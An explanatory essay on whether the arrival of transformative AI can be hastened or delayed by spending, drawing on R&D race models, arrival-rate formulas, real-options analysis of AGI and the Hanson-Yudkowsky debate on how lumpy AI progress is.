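# Whether Progress Toward Transformative AI Is Controllable or Random, and What That Means for Research Spending

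## The two views, and how randomness, predictability and control differ

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People disagree widely about when it will arrive and, less visibly, about how much control spending gives over the date. Some think that companies and governments are building it much as they would build a railway, so that more money brings the date forward and less money pushes it back. Others think that it depends on ideas nobody has had yet, and that no amount of money can ensure an idea comes in a given year. A good deal of spending depends on which view is closer to the truth. A company that wants AI sooner and a government that wants it later are both assuming that their actions can change the date. A foundation that pays for safety research (research meant to make advanced AI less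 likely to cause a catastrophe) is relying on an estimate of how much time is left.

### What would arrive, and what goes into it

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Under its more detailed definition, a system could qualify in any of several ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the work that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Or it could drive the transition directly, as a sufficiently advanced surveillance or weapons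 system might. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* distinguishes this demanding definition from looser talk of a fourth industrial revolution.

In one respect, though, the bar for transformative AI is lower than the bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all human cognitive work. A system that was superb at science and poor at everything else could be transformative without being AGI. Many writers give dates for AGI or for superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything), and these dates don't quite apply to transformative AI.

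A timeline is a probability distribution over the date transformative AI will arrive, with some chance by 2030 and a higher chance by 2040. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but warned that the question seemed like the kind that is nearly impossible to forecast. Timelines in late 2026 are mostly shorter but still vary widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together two people who disagree about an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts that chance at around 20 percent,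 and his median date for full automation is 2040.

A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can change because the forecaster learns something or because the arrival date itself moves. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) described going, over three months, from expecting superintelligence in the better part of a decade at the earliest to expecting AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel had learned something and revised an estimate, but had done nothing to change the date. If governments had closed half the world's AI data centres during those three months, forecasters would also have revised their estimates, this time because the date itself had moved. People who pay to have AI sooner or later are paying to move the date.

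The inputs to AI research are computing power (compute), researchers, data, and the money that buys them. Developers spend compute on training models, running them, and experiments. Researchers look for better methods, and when one reaches the same capability with less compute, the gain is called algorithmic progress. AI systems could also do this research themselves, as Patel's revised forecast requires, and they would then be both a product of the field and one of its inputs.

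### The deliberate-process view

On the deliberate-process view, capability follows from these inputs by a rule steady enough to plan around. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gives a strong version of this view in *Three Observations* (2025). He writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly compute and data. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input grows by the same factor, so if going from one unit of resources to ten brings a certain gain, going from ten to a hundred brings the same gain again. Each step is much more expensive than the last, but Altman writes that spending more money still appears to bring "continuous and predictable gains".

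On this account, people influence when transformative AI arrives by choosing how much to spend. Suppose it requires three tenfold increases in resources over today's systems. It would then arrive in six years if the industry multiplied its resources by ten every two years, or in twelve if each increase took four years. This holds even if nobody yet understands how the final system will work, because the rule only links spending to capability.

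The deliberate-process view is compatible with luck in research. Thousands of researchers try thousands of small improvements, and although many fail, total progress is still steady because the luck averages out. Similarly, an insurer cannot tell which house will burn down this year but has a good idea how many will. Luck averages out only if progress is not too lumpy, where lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. If all progress depends on one discovery, luck in making that discovery cannot be offset by luck elsewhere.

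### The random-arrival view

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, holds something close to the random-arrival view. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become AGI as he defines it, however much compute and engineering companies put into them. His definition is demanding enough that an AGI could, for instance, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He thinks language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that someone will find sooner or later.

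Byrnes's main argument is that the human brain already runs at least one simple and very powerful learning algorithm. The brain's design fits in a rather small genome, and evolution did not change it much between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with that one design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the savannah. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars without working out how the cortex does this, but Byrnes does not take their failure as a sign that the answer must be complicated. People were confused about causal inference for decades too, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a framework that looks simple in hindsight.

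An idea of this sort would be hard to schedule. A manager can schedule work after listing its parts, but anyone who could say exactly which idea was missing would already have most of it. Until then, a bigger budget pays for more people to look, without guaranteeing when they will find anything.

*Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) formalizes the view by modeling a firm or government agency that pays for AGI research year after year. The profit it could earn by launching its current system jumps up with each breakthrough and down with each backlash. These jumps follow a compound Poisson process, which means that they occur randomly and independently at a given average rate, and that their sizes are random too. The firm or agency can know the average rate without knowing when the next jump will come.

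Even if AI needs a breakthrough, it may not be far off, though sceptics often treat "it needs a breakthrough" as if it meant "not in my lifetime". The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), assumes for the sake of argument that AGI needs a discovery as big as the one behind language models, or even as big as deep learning, the broader method they rest on. He still estimates a 25 percent chance that someone will make the discovery within the next three to five years.

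Many people hold some of each view. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, expressed both in a single answer to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He said companies love to scale up pretraining, the stage at which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, because it is a very low-risk investment that they know will yield something. Research is much harder to invest in, he said, because all a company can really do is tell its researchers to go and come up with something. Sutskever divides recent history the same way, into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to about 2025, and now a return to research with much bigger computers. If that is right, the deliberate-process view may describe some periods or inputs well and others badly.

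### Randomness, forecasting and control

On the deliberate-process view, progress is orderly, predictable and under someone's control. On the random-arrival view, it is none of these. But these claims are separable. A process is random if the same inputs can lead to different results. How predictable it is depends on what an observer knows beforehand. It is controllable if some actor has a choice that would change the outcome, or at least the odds.

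Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse decades ahead, to within seconds, but they cannot change it. Physicists cannot predict when a single radioactive atom will decay, and in ordinary conditions they cannot speed up or delay the decay either. People who hear that breakthroughs are random and conclude that effort is pointless seem to be thinking of something like the atom.

A lottery shows what is wrong with that conclusion. If there are a million tickets and one prize, a person who buys one ticket has a one-in-a-million chance, and a person who buys half of them has an even chance. Neither can know whether they will win, but each has set their own odds exactly by deciding how much to spend. With a bridge, by contrast, engineers can forecast roughly when it will open, and the government paying for it can add crews to open it sooner or cancel it.

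The deliberate-process view treats transformative AI like a bridge, and the random-arrival view, in its bleakest version, treats it like an atom. People also hold the other two positions, even if they would not describe them this way. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), recalls that the novelist Vernor Vinge expected a technological singularity, a point at which AI races beyond human understanding, between 2005 and 2030. Vinge also wrote in 1993 that if the singularity could happen it would, even if every government understood the threat and dreaded it, because a country that outlawed the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. He therefore treated the singularity like an eclipse, as something people could predict, though only to within 25 years, but could not prevent.

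Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that smarter-than-human AI built with anything like present methods would be lethal, are closer to the lottery view. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they decline to name a date. They write that Leo Szilard could warn the United States in 1939 that nuclear weapons were possible, but could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares still want humanity to react soon despite this uncertainty, which makes sense only if people can change what happens without being able to foresee it.

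Randomness is also different from unpredictability. A single carbon-14 atom may decay at any moment, but a gram contains so many atoms that physicists can predict with great confidence that half of them will decay in about 5,700 years. Conversely, a process can be unpredictable without being random. Suppose a burglar tries every code on a safe in numerical order. The owner, who knows the combination, could predict the minute the door will open, but the burglar can't. A second burglar starting from the other end would shorten the longest possible wait. Research may be more like the safe than the atom, in that the answer already exists and finding it looks like luck only because we don't know it. Whether discovery is random or only looks random makes little difference to someone deciding how many researchers to fund.

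A deliberate effort can also produce surprising results. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI has for years tracked and deliberately lowered pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model (one fresh from pretraining) predicts unseen text. OpenAI finds out only afterwards what a model with lower loss can do, and it expects further transformative abilities at the next levels without knowing what they will be. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, a company could hit its loss target exactly on schedule and not know, on the day, whether it had built transformative AI.

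### Controllable by whom, and in which direction

Controllability is the degree to which a particular actor can change the timeline by choosing its inputs. The term means very little unless the actor is specified. If every government and company gave up AI research tomorrow and enforced the decision, transformative AI would presumably not arrive for a very long time, so almost anyone would say the world as a whole can control the timeline. But no single actor decides for the whole world, and the actors that do exist have much less influence over the timeline.

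Whether an event counts as random depends on whose position is considered. Gries and Naudé include public fear of AI and growing regulation among the backlashes that may strike a firm without warning. A firm can reasonably treat these as random, but the government that writes the regulation chooses it. Gries and Naudé also conclude that the search for AGI will be too slow and too expensive for most private firms, which leaves it to governments such as those of the United States and China and to a few giants such as Google or Alibaba. If so, very few actors can influence the timeline, and Gries and Naudé see some advantage in that because a small group may find it easier to coordinate.

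States may have powers that laboratories lack. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) describes a "runway", a period in which the theory of AGI is settled enough for a crash programme to bring AGI years nearer. Levin and Maas thought the field had most likely not reached its runway yet, but might already be on it. They also allowed that there might never be one, because a single hard-to-predict discovery could complete AGI using existing equipment, in which case government spending could not have brought it much nearer. At the time, they believed that only a few of the richest states could pay for such a programme, which they compared to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which took about 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak. Five years later, Patel remarked to Sutskever that investing 1 percent of GDP in AI had come to feel normal, and Sutskever replied by talking about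 companies announcing enormous sums. The set of actors able to spend on that scale can evidently change within a few years.

A single laboratory has complete control over its own models but perhaps very little over the timeline, which depends on when any laboratory first develops transformative AI. If it stops while four rivals carry on, it may delay only its own work. In its post on pretraining loss, OpenAI therefore proposes that developers commit to common limits, measured partly by loss, and not exceed them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone. Such a limit slows the frontier only if the other developers keep to it as well.

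A single donor has even less influence, and how much depends on where the money goes. The useful measure is marginal value, the benefit of one more unit of spending given what everyone else already spends. Ten million dollars would add 0.01% to the budget of a field that spends $100 billion a year, but 10% to that of a field that spends $100 million. So a donor with no detectable influence over the date of transformative AI could still have considerable influence over a smaller line of work that needs to be finished before then.

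People who can speed up progress cannot necessarily slow it down or stop it. A company can hasten progress by spending more, but if it spends less, its rivals may simply hire the people it lets go. Smith thinks governments and laboratories could engineer a slowdown if they were frightened enough, but strongly rejects the idea that they could engineer a complete halt. In Smith's example, halving the pace delays an intelligence explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Smith regards this gain as small, though someone with an urgent use for five more years might disagree.

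Byrnes doubts that the measures now proposed to slow AI would work even that well. He estimates that human-level AGI will need roughly one consumer gaming graphics card, both to train from scratch and to run. He thinks the people most likely to find the missing algorithm are researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their findings openly, and a cap on large data centres would not affect them. Byrnes would much prefer AGI to come later, and worries that campaigns against language models may even give these researchers cover, since they too can say that they dislike language models. Two people who want exactly the same delay will therefore disagree about the cap if one thinks the scarce input is compute and the other thinks it is an idea.

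### What an arrival rate is

The randomness of a breakthrough can be described by its arrival rate, also called the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that each year brings a 10 percent chance that someone makes the breakthrough transformative AI needs. The average wait is then about ten years, just as it takes six throws of a die, on average, to get a six. The actual wait could be much shorter or longer. The breakthrough is more likely than not to come within seven years, but there is about a one in three chance that it takes more than ten.

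If the rate stays at 10 percent whatever happens, the process is memoryless: the chance of success does not depend on how long people have already waited. After nine years without success, the average wait is still ten more years.

The 10 percent could be fixed, like the atom's rate of decay, or it could be like the ticket buyer's odds, in which case more researchers or more compute would raise it. The deliberate-process view also leaves control uncertain, because a steady rule linking inputs to capability is of little use to a funder who cannot change the inputs noticeably. Economists measure how strongly an outcome responds to an input with an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in the pace of progress that follows a one percent change in an input. A high elasticity could make spending to speed up or slow down progress very valuable even if every breakthrough were a matter of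 luck, while an elasticity near zero would make it a poor purchase even if progress were perfectly predictable. A funder therefore needs to know how far the timeline moves when a particular actor changes a particular input.

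## Breakthroughs as random arrivals at a rate that effort can raise

Since the 1970s, economists who study research and development have had a simple model in which discoveries arrive at random but come sooner, on average, when people spend more looking for them. People who disagree about control over AI timelines are often disagreeing about the elasticity in this model, meaning how strongly the rate of discovery responds to spending, even if they never mention the model.

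### The arrival-rate formula

Let *h* be the arrival rate of a breakthrough and *R* the yearly spending on the search for it. Then

*h* = *a* × *R*ᵉ

The constant *a* is larger for easier problems. The exponent *e* is the elasticity, so a one percent increase in spending raises the arrival rate *h* by about *e* percent. If spending stays constant, the average wait is 1/*h* years, and the chance that the breakthrough has come by year *t* is 1 − exp(−*ht*).

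Suppose again that a breakthrough has a ten-year average wait at today's spending, so that *h* is 0.1 per year, and that *e* is 0.5. If the funder doubles the budget, the arrival rate rises by a factor of the square root of two, to about 0.141 per year, and the average wait falls to 7.1 years. The chance of a breakthrough within five years rises from 39 percent to 51 percent, but there is still a 24 percent chance that ten years will pass without one. To halve the average wait, the funder would have to quadruple the budget.

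Other elasticities give very different returns. Each row here starts from the same ten-year average wait.

| Elasticity | Average wait if spending doubles | Average wait if spending halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 0.1 | 9.3 years | 10.7 years |
| 0.5 | 7.1 years | 14.1 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 20 years |

An elasticity of one would mean that the thousandth researcher adds as much as the first. Most economists expect a lower elasticity within a single laboratory, because people follow the most promising leads first and later recruits either get poorer leads or duplicate someone else's work.

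The same exponent appears in models without randomness. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) makes the pace of AI progress depend on research compute with an elasticity of 0.5, so that four times the compute doubles the pace. Gan assumed this value and did not estimate it. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. If a laboratory halved the share of compute it gave to research, the period would last about 25 months with constant total compute, but it lasts 22 months in the model because total compute doubles every six months. Growth has a similar effect on a random search. If spending rises every year, the arrival rate rises too, and the average wait is shorter than it would be at today's rate.

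### What rivals add

*Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race between several identical firms. Each firm pays once at the start and finishes at a random date. Paying more raises a firm's arrival rate, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Because each firm's luck is independent of the others', their arrival rates add up. If ten laboratories would each need ten years on average, the first success among them will take one year on average, and each laboratory has a one in ten chance of winning.

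As more firms join Loury's race, each invests less because its chance of winning is smaller, but the first success still comes sooner. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes the model so that firms pay running costs until one succeeds. In this version, each firm works harder when it has more rivals. A firm that wins today gains the prize but gives up its place in the race. Rivals make that place less valuable, so winning today is worth more relative to staying in the race.

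In *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) warned against reading too much into the contrast between the models, since one is about a lump sum and the other about a rate of spending. A firm that spends faster may still spend less in total if the race ends sooner. Vickers also sketched a mixed case in which a firm pays for laboratories at the outset and for researchers until someone succeeds. AI companies look more like this, because they build data centres in advance and then pay for staff and electricity while the work continues.

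Competition speeds up discovery in both models, but some of the spending is wasteful. Suppose an eleventh laboratory joins the ten above. It has one chance in eleven of taking the whole prize, but it shortens the average wait for the first success only from twelve months to about eleven. Most of its expected gain would come at the expense of the other ten. This is why, in Loury's model, each firm invests more than would be best for society and, under some conditions, too many firms enter. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also concluded that competition in research could push innovation past the socially best level, with firms working too fast and taking too few risks.

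Some duplication is useful, however, because when nobody knows which attempt will succeed, a second attempt raises the chance that one of them does. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* accepts this but argues that competing firms may duplicate far more than it justifies. Whether a race is too fast or too slow also depends on what the discovery is worth to everyone else. If the public gains far more than the winner does, a race that looks wasteful to the firms may still be too slow for the public. If the discovery is dangerous, even a race without duplication may be too fast.

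Rival laboratories speed up a breakthrough much less if their chances of success are correlated. If two laboratories try the same ideas in the same order, the breakthrough comes no sooner than the faster one would have reached it alone. Vickers studied cases between complete independence and complete overlap, and found that fewer firms stay in the race as the correlation rises. With an elasticity *e* of 0.5, doubling one laboratory's budget raises its arrival rate by 41 percent, but using the same money to found a second, independent laboratory doubles the rate for the field. AI companies read many of the same papers and hire from one another, so their chances of success are probably substantially correlated. A funder who wants a breakthrough sooner may therefore get more from an unfashionable approach than from another laboratory that copies the leaders.

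*A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992), by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, extends the lottery from a single prize to a whole economy. In its simplest version, innovations arrive at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, and each one raises productivity by a fixed factor and drives the previous innovator out of business. If an innovation arrives every ten years on average and raises productivity by 20 percent, growth averages about 1.8 percent a year, although some decades will have no innovations and others may have three. Doubling the number of researchers would double average growth, but no one could control how many innovations arrived in a particular decade.

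Aghion and Howitt also found that firms might do too little research, because an innovator ignores the help it gives to every later innovator, who will start from a higher level of technology. It also ignores the profits its rivals lose, which encourages too much research, and either effect can be larger. If firms expect a lot of research in the future, they do less today, because a winner will not keep its monopoly for long.

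### Memorylessness, and research that builds on itself

In Aghion and Howitt's model, knowledge accumulates from one innovation to the next, but the search for each innovation is memoryless, as it is in the patent races of Loury and of Lee and Wilde. The arrival rate depends only on current effort, not on past effort in the same search. This makes the mathematics much easier, because a firm's best plan at the start is still its best plan five years later if nobody has succeeded.

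Vickers considered two rivals in these models, one with a large stock of knowledge but no discovery yet, and one that has just started. If both do the same amount of research this year, they have the same chance of success. Neither can be ahead of the other, so Vickers concluded that such models are "not really models of races at all".

For some searches this is a reasonable approximation. A company that tests unrelated chemicals for a medical effect may learn very little from one failure about the next chemical, provided it has a very large supply of them. It is much harder to believe about a field like AI, where researchers reuse one another's code, build on partial results, and learn from experiments that went wrong. (Failures may also lead people to revise their view of how hard the problem is, but that changes their estimate of the arrival rate and not the rate itself.)

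In a memoryless search, a year's funding raises the chance of a breakthrough only in that year. If research builds on itself, the same money also raises the chance of success in later years, so spending early is worth more than the formula suggests. A cut in this year's budget may then delay a discovery that nobody expected for another decade.

In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) made the arrival rate depend on past effort as well as current effort. One part of a firm's chance of success depends on its current effort and another on its stock of knowledge. Effort adds to the stock, while forgetting, for instance when staff leave, reduces it. If the stock has no effect on success, the model becomes the memoryless one.

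The two versions differ most clearly when funding stops. In the memoryless model, the arrival rate drops to zero at once. In Doraszelski's, it falls to the level the stock of knowledge supports and then declines as people forget. A laboratory could therefore make a discovery after it has stopped trying. Doraszelski gives the example of researchers who grow bacterial cultures. Even if they started no new cultures after today, one already in the incubator might be the one they wanted.

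Doraszelski also found that a firm tends to reduce its effort as its knowledge grows, and that the firm behind eventually works harder than the leader. One of the paper's examples is the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics entered the race in 1998, the publicly funded Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up its work. Celera, which had started as the underdog, finished a draft in 2000. The example shows a project speeding up in response to a rival, but it is only one case, and sequencing a genome was by then closer to a large engineering job than to a search for a missing idea.

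Earlier economic models included memory in simpler ways. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, let a firm's arrival rate rise with the time it had already spent on research. They assumed that one firm alone could expect a profit but that two firms racing to the end would both expect a loss. Under those conditions, even a tiny head start for one firm keeps the other out of the race, although the other could still have won by luck. The leader will be the first to have enough experience to expect a profit from staying in, whatever its rival does. The follower can foresee that it will have to quit at that point, so it never starts.

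That result is too strong to describe most real races. Fudenberg and colleagues got a more believable one by dividing the research into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention, such as working out the idea behind a research programme, before it can develop something to patent. A follower may get lucky in the first stage and jump ahead, so it has a reason to keep going.

Stages also change the odds over time. If a breakthrough is a single memoryless step with a ten-year average wait, the chance that it comes in the first year is almost 10 percent. If it takes two such steps in sequence, each with a five-year average wait, the total average is the same, but the chance of finishing both in the first year is less than 2 percent. When researchers complete the first step, the expected wait drops from ten years to five. Outsiders who can see that the step is complete can then make a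 better forecast than they could from elapsed time alone.

Later papers examined how firms' effort changes during such a race. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found that in a two-stage race the leader does more research than the follower, and that both increase their effort if the follower draws level. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) also found that the leader tries harder and that effort rises as the gap narrows. The arrival rate in these models therefore depends on how close the race is as well as on how much money the firms have.

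Doraszelski was not satisfied with this reply. Within each stage the search is still memoryless, so a firm that has worked on a stage for years is no nearer to finishing it than one that began yesterday. In these models, a firm that falls behind also tends to fall further behind, whereas several empirical studies had found cases of laggards spending more to catch up. Doraszelski and the people he was criticising agree that effort affects when a breakthrough arrives, but they differ over how much of the effect comes from this year's effort and how much from that of earlier years.

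### AGI as an option that jumps in value

Gries and Naudé apply random arrivals to AGI to ask how long an investor should keep paying for research. They treat AGI as a real option, which is an opportunity to invest later without an obligation to do so. Waiting has value because better news may arrive. At each moment the firm can launch the system it has, continue research at a constant yearly cost, or give up.

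In Gries and Naudé's main equation, the profit the firm could earn by launching changes only when there is a jump, and each jump changes it by its current level times the size of the jump. They chose jumps because of AI's history. In Britain, the critical Lighthill report of 1973 ended a phase of investment. In the 1980s, companies rushed into expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, and hundreds of AI firms went bankrupt when the systems proved too expensive. Advances in deep learning in 2006 then set off another boom.

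The firm should launch once its potential profit crosses a threshold, which rises as research bills and the interest on them accumulate. How soon that happens depends mostly on how much jumps change potential profit per year on average. Suppose a jump comes every two years on average, 60 percent of jumps are breakthroughs that add 30 percent to potential profit, and the rest are backlashes that remove 20 percent. The average jump is then a gain of 10 percent, or roughly 5 percent a year. More frequent jumps may bring the launch closer if breakthroughs sufficiently outweigh backlashes, but the expected wait is infinite if backlashes outweigh breakthroughs.

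Gries and Naudé's model includes no figures in dollars or years, so their conclusion that AGI would take too long and cost too much for most private firms depends on their judgement that the threshold is high and the drift is slow.

Later events partly support that judgement. By 2025, spending 1 percent of GDP had come to feel normal to Patel. For the United States alone, that would be about $300 billion a year, far more than almost any firm could afford. Google, one of the giants Gries and Naudé named, is among the leading developers in 2026. But so are OpenAI and Anthropic, which began as small private organisations. Both were among the six leading AI and chip companies that, as Gan recounts, signed a White House accord on safety controls in September 2026.

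Such companies could probably get so far partly because they were able to earn money before reaching AGI. The firm in Gries and Naudé's model has only costs until its single launch. Actual AI companies sell each generation of their models while they work on the next, and investors can judge them by those sales. Long and expensive research is much easier to sustain if customers pay for some of it along the way.

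The model's assumption that breakthroughs occur at a fixed frequency, regardless of the firm's spending, matters more for the question of control. Higher research costs raise the profit the firm needs before a launch is worthwhile, but they do not make the next breakthrough come sooner. The firm is paying to keep researching until a breakthrough arrives.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another real-options model of AGI, has the technology's value move randomly and continuously rather than in jumps. It argues that adding jumps would not change its conclusions about racing, because they depend on what the competitors stand to win or lose at the end. For some purposes, then, whether the value moves continuously or in jumps may matter less than whether spending can affect that movement.

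### A rate that no spending changes

In the extreme version of the random-arrival view, the elasticity is zero. If that were true of all spending in the world, a tenfold increase would not bring transformative AI closer, and closing every laboratory would not delay it. Few people, if any, seem to believe this. Loury's model rules it out by assuming that a firm that spends nothing has no chance of a discovery.

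Gries and Naudé fix the frequency of breakthroughs, but they do not argue that research effort has no effect on it. Other economists fix the speed of research to concentrate on a different problem. In the race modeled by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm is either working or not, and cannot work faster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make a similar assumption about AI in *Racing to Ruin*, where each firm advances at a constant speed until it chooses to stop, and only disaster is random. In such models, money cannot speed up progress, but the people in charge can still halt it.

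Byrnes may come closest to the extreme view among people who write about AI, but only about spending on language models, for which his position implies an elasticity of about zero. More researchers working with toy models would presumably speed up the discovery of the algorithm he thinks is missing. Vinge's fatalism was also limited, since his argument implies that one government has little influence on the date but leaves open whether all governments together would have more.

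A small elasticity is easier to defend. Loury's model allows for one at high levels of spending, where each extra dollar adds less to the arrival rate. But this is still a stronger claim than it looks. With an elasticity of 0.1, cutting search spending by 99 percent would lengthen a ten-year average wait to only about 16 years. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same cut would lengthen it to 100 years. The formula is unreliable far from observed spending levels, and a field could perhaps lose many of its researchers before it lost the few who mattered. But anyone who expects a cut of that size to add only six years to the wait needs to explain why 99 percent of the spending made so little difference.

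## One large breakthrough or many small ones

A single breakthrough that takes ten years on average is very hard to predict. It has a 5 percent chance of coming within about six months and a 5 percent chance of taking thirty years or more. If transformative AI instead needs a hundred smaller advances, one after another, that together also take ten years on average, the total time is much easier to predict, even though the timing of each advance is just as random.

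### How luck averages out

If a step arrives at a constant random rate, the standard deviation of the wait (a measure of how far waits typically fall from the average) equals the average wait. When *n* equal steps in sequence take an average of ten years in total, each wait has an average and a standard deviation of 10/*n* years. If the steps are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up to 100/*n*, so the standard deviation of the total is the square root of that, or 10/√*n* years.

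| Number of steps | Standard deviation | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 0.5 to 30 years |
| 4 | 5 years | 3.4 to 19.4 years |
| 10 | 3.2 years | 5.4 to 15.7 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 8.4 to 11.7 years |

With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the budget cuts the average wait to 7.1 years in every row, but the funder might not be able to tell that the extra money helped. Suppose two worlds differ only in that one spends twice as much. The world that spends more reaches transformative AI first only 59 percent of the time if it takes one step, but 99 percent of the time if it takes a hundred. People who have seen a few big discoveries arrive at odd moments may conclude that money has no influence on them, even though they have seen too few to judge.

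The square-root rule assumes that the steps are equal. Suppose 99 small steps take five years in total, and one hard step takes another five on average. The standard deviation is then about five years, almost all of it from the hard step. The date is hard to predict even though there are a hundred steps, because the uncertainty depends mostly on the largest step's share of the wait.

The rule also assumes that the steps are independent, but a chip shortage or a popular but mistaken research approach could slow many advances together. If the waiting times for the hundred steps have a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, the standard deviation is 3.3 years instead of one, and dividing the work into smaller steps never brings it below about 3.2 years.

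Uncertainty about the rate of progress does not average out over many small steps. If a forecaster thinks the steps will take either five years in total or fifteen, with equal probability, the forecast has a standard deviation of about five years even if there are a thousand steps. Much of the disagreement about AI timelines probably comes from uncertainty about the rate, so wide timelines are weak evidence that transformative AI depends on one big discovery.

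### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpiness

Since 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued with Yudkowsky about how lumpy AI progress is. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their original blog posts and some later material. Their main dispute was whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely, and expected a jump in capability over weeks or hours. Hanson also expected rapid change, but spread across the world. Lumpiness matters here because a team could leave everyone else behind by finding one huge advance, but not by finding one of ten thousand small ones.

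Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, when it should have pulled ahead of the industry if a few key insights were enough. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

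Yudkowsky's main example was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees have brains with much the same parts, so a fairly small improvement in design seems to have produced an enormous difference in ability. He accepted that this was only suggestive. He also argued that an AI able to improve its own design would probably either stall or take off, because progress would look gradual to people only if returns diminished at just the right rate. One example of stalling is Eurisko, an early program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb. It improved itself for a while and then ran out of useful changes.

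Hanson replied that economies have always contained such feedback. A larger population has more inventors, for instance, and cheaper transport makes larger markets possible, yet none of this has let one group take over the world. He preferred theories of innovation that economists had tested on many cases. Yudkowsky answered that the inventors in all those cases had the same kind of brain, so the theories were little help in predicting what happens when the inventor's brain improves as well.

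Yudkowsky's argument about brains is partly about a different kind of lumpiness, in which many small, predictable steps lead to a sudden effect. He compared AI development to adding bricks to a pile of uranium, where each brick makes little difference until the pile reaches critical mass and the reaction runs away. Someone adding a brick a day could forecast that moment quite well. The date of a sudden effect can therefore be predictable even if there is no gradual warning. Byrnes's simple algorithm, which nobody has found yet, would be lumpy in a way that makes the date unpredictable.

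The argument revived when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo Zero. This program learned the board game Go by playing against itself for three days, without studying any human games, and became the strongest version of AlphaGo yet. It was also simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that centuries of human knowledge about Go had turned out to be unnecessary. In about two years, programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky had lost money betting against such rapid progress, and he took the result as a sign that reality was even more extreme than his own position.

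Hanson was not persuaded. He wrote in 2018 that one very large earthquake should hardly change estimates of how earthquakes vary in size, and that one large advance in AI should hardly change the estimate for AI, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. He proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually concentrated in a few large advances. If it is, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. But earlier research had found that citations have nearly the same distribution in most disciplines once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year.

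This evidence is weaker than it looks. The citation curve has a long tail in every field, so its similarity across fields shows that they are about equally uneven, but gives little indication of how uneven they are. Hanson also noted that researchers might cite a paper according to how it ranks among the year's advances rather than how large an advance it is, though he thought this unlikely. If they did, the curve would look the same whether progress came from a few large advances or many small ones.

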